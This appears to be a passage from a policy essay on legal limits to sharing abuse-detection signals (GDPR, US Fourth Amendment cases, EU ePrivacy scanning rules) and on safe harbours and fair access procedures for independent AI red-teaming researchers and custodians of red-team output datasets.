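Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person. An account name or email address nearly always qualifies, even if it doesn't include the person's real name. A company that shares one needs a legal basis, and the regulation further restricts data about criminal offences. These restrictions matter for Lantern because a signal can imply that someone has groomed a child.

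The hash of a propaganda film usually doesn't identify anyone by itself. But when company B matches it to an upload, B's record of the match is personal data about the user. The hash of a victim's photograph is a harder case because some organisations may be able to connect it with the victim. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for one organisation but not another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the person. The same hash could therefore be personal data for the hotline that holds the photograph but not for a company that has only the hash.

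BSR warned that a leak from Lantern could lead vigilantes to attack users or police to detain them unjustly. Deleting the data afterwards might not undo the harm. An incorrect signal makes this worse, so privacy and accuracy can't be treated as separate problems. The time limits BSR recommended would help with both, because old signals are more likely to be out of date.

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. A company that searches at the government's direction may become its agent, and a court may then exclude evidence the company found without a warrant. This is one reason federal law requires providers to report CSAM but not to look for it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC is a government body or agent.

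Courts also disagree about whether investigators need a warrant to open files after a hash match. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit allowed a detective to open files without a warrant because a company's software had already matched their hashes to known CSAM. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant because no one at Google had opened the defendant's files before reporting them. Human review by the company before it reports a match can therefore protect the prosecution's case as well as innocent users.

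The EU's ePrivacy rules protect private messages more strictly than public posts. In December 2020, the EU applied these rules to online messaging and web-based email, which put the legality of voluntary scanning in doubt. A temporary regulation in 2021 allowed these services to keep scanning for child sexual abuse, and legislators extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026. Companies that scan private messages after that date need a further extension or another legal basis. The regulation never covered scanning for terrorist content, so GIFCT members couldn't use it to justify checking private messages against the database.

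### Safe harbours from AI companies

Researchers who test commercial models depend on companies that their findings may embarrass. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI developers and found that their terms generally prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some companies ran special access programmes, but applicants without connections might never receive a reply. These observations came partly from informal discussions with colleagues, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

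Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. With a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, such as keeping details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. With a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend those researchers' accounts. It would also offer independent review of access requests and an appeals process, and reinstate accounts suspended by mistake.

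The proposal would also let universities or non-profits authorise researchers. This would reduce favouritism, unless the company chose only friendly organisations as partners. The company could trace each organisation's use of the model and hold that organisation responsible for misuse.

A company can promise not to sue testers, but it can't prevent a criminal prosecution, so its promise wouldn't protect a tester who generated CSAM from being prosecuted. The promise also wouldn't give researchers access to outputs the company already holds.

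By February 2025, a few companies had adopted parts of the proposal, but *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

| Company | Protection by February 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for research on "model issues" and some academic safety research | Unclear which activities it covers |
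| Anthropic | Rewards for finding new jailbreaks that work broadly in high-risk areas | Covers a narrow set of flaws |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and adversarial attacks, if researchers report flaws properly | No explicit legal promise |
| Google | Rewards and legal protection for security research | Doesn't cover wider safety research |
| Meta | Rewards and legal protection for security research | Meta alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith |

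OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the proposal, so outside pressure had some effect. But the changes mostly expanded what researchers may test. They did much less to make decisions about access independent, which is the part of the proposal that would most help researchers who want to study stored outputs.

### Fair decisions by dataset custodians

Suppose a researcher suspects that the red team's grader missed many harmful answers and asks to examine the 10,000 outputs. If the red team decides on the request itself, it can protect its reputation by refusing and give security as the reason. The owner of an ordinary gated dataset makes this kind of decision. IBBIS avoids this conflict of interest by leaving the decision to an expert committee.

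A custodian can adapt several safeguards that Longpre and colleagues propose. It can publish its criteria for access, which should cover the applicant's identity, purpose and ability to protect the material, but not whether the results might embarrass the red team. Someone who didn't produce the data should decide on each application within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and give the applicant a reason. A different person should hear any appeal. If a full explanation would reveal a security weakness, the custodian can give the applicant a short one and show the full one to the person hearing the appeal.

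Not all of the proposal applies to custodians. An AI company can admit researchers first and judge their conduct later, because it can close an account at any time. A custodian can't take back a file once it has shared it, so it needs to vet applicants first. If researchers use the material on a secure server instead, the custodian can admit more people with lighter checks and rely on logs to detect misuse. Before refusing applicants who fail the checks for receiving a copy, the custodian should therefore consider them for server access or let them send in a grader for it to run.

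Governments can also take the decision about who gets access away from the company. Klyman and colleagues point to the Digital Services Act, which requires large social media platforms to give approved researchers access to data. National regulators approve the researchers, although a platform can ask for changes to a request if granting it would compromise security or trade secrets. A similar rule could require AI companies to give researchers access to outputs that are harmful but lawful. Such a rule would be too burdensome for a small university team, which could instead ask its university to appoint someone outside the project to hear appeals.

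Custodians should also publish how many requests they received and refused, how long decisions took and how many appeals succeeded. A high refusal rate wouldn't prove unfairness, since many applicants might be unqualified. But if a custodian refused most of the researchers who wanted to check its own results and accepted nearly everyone else, outsiders would have good reason to ask why.
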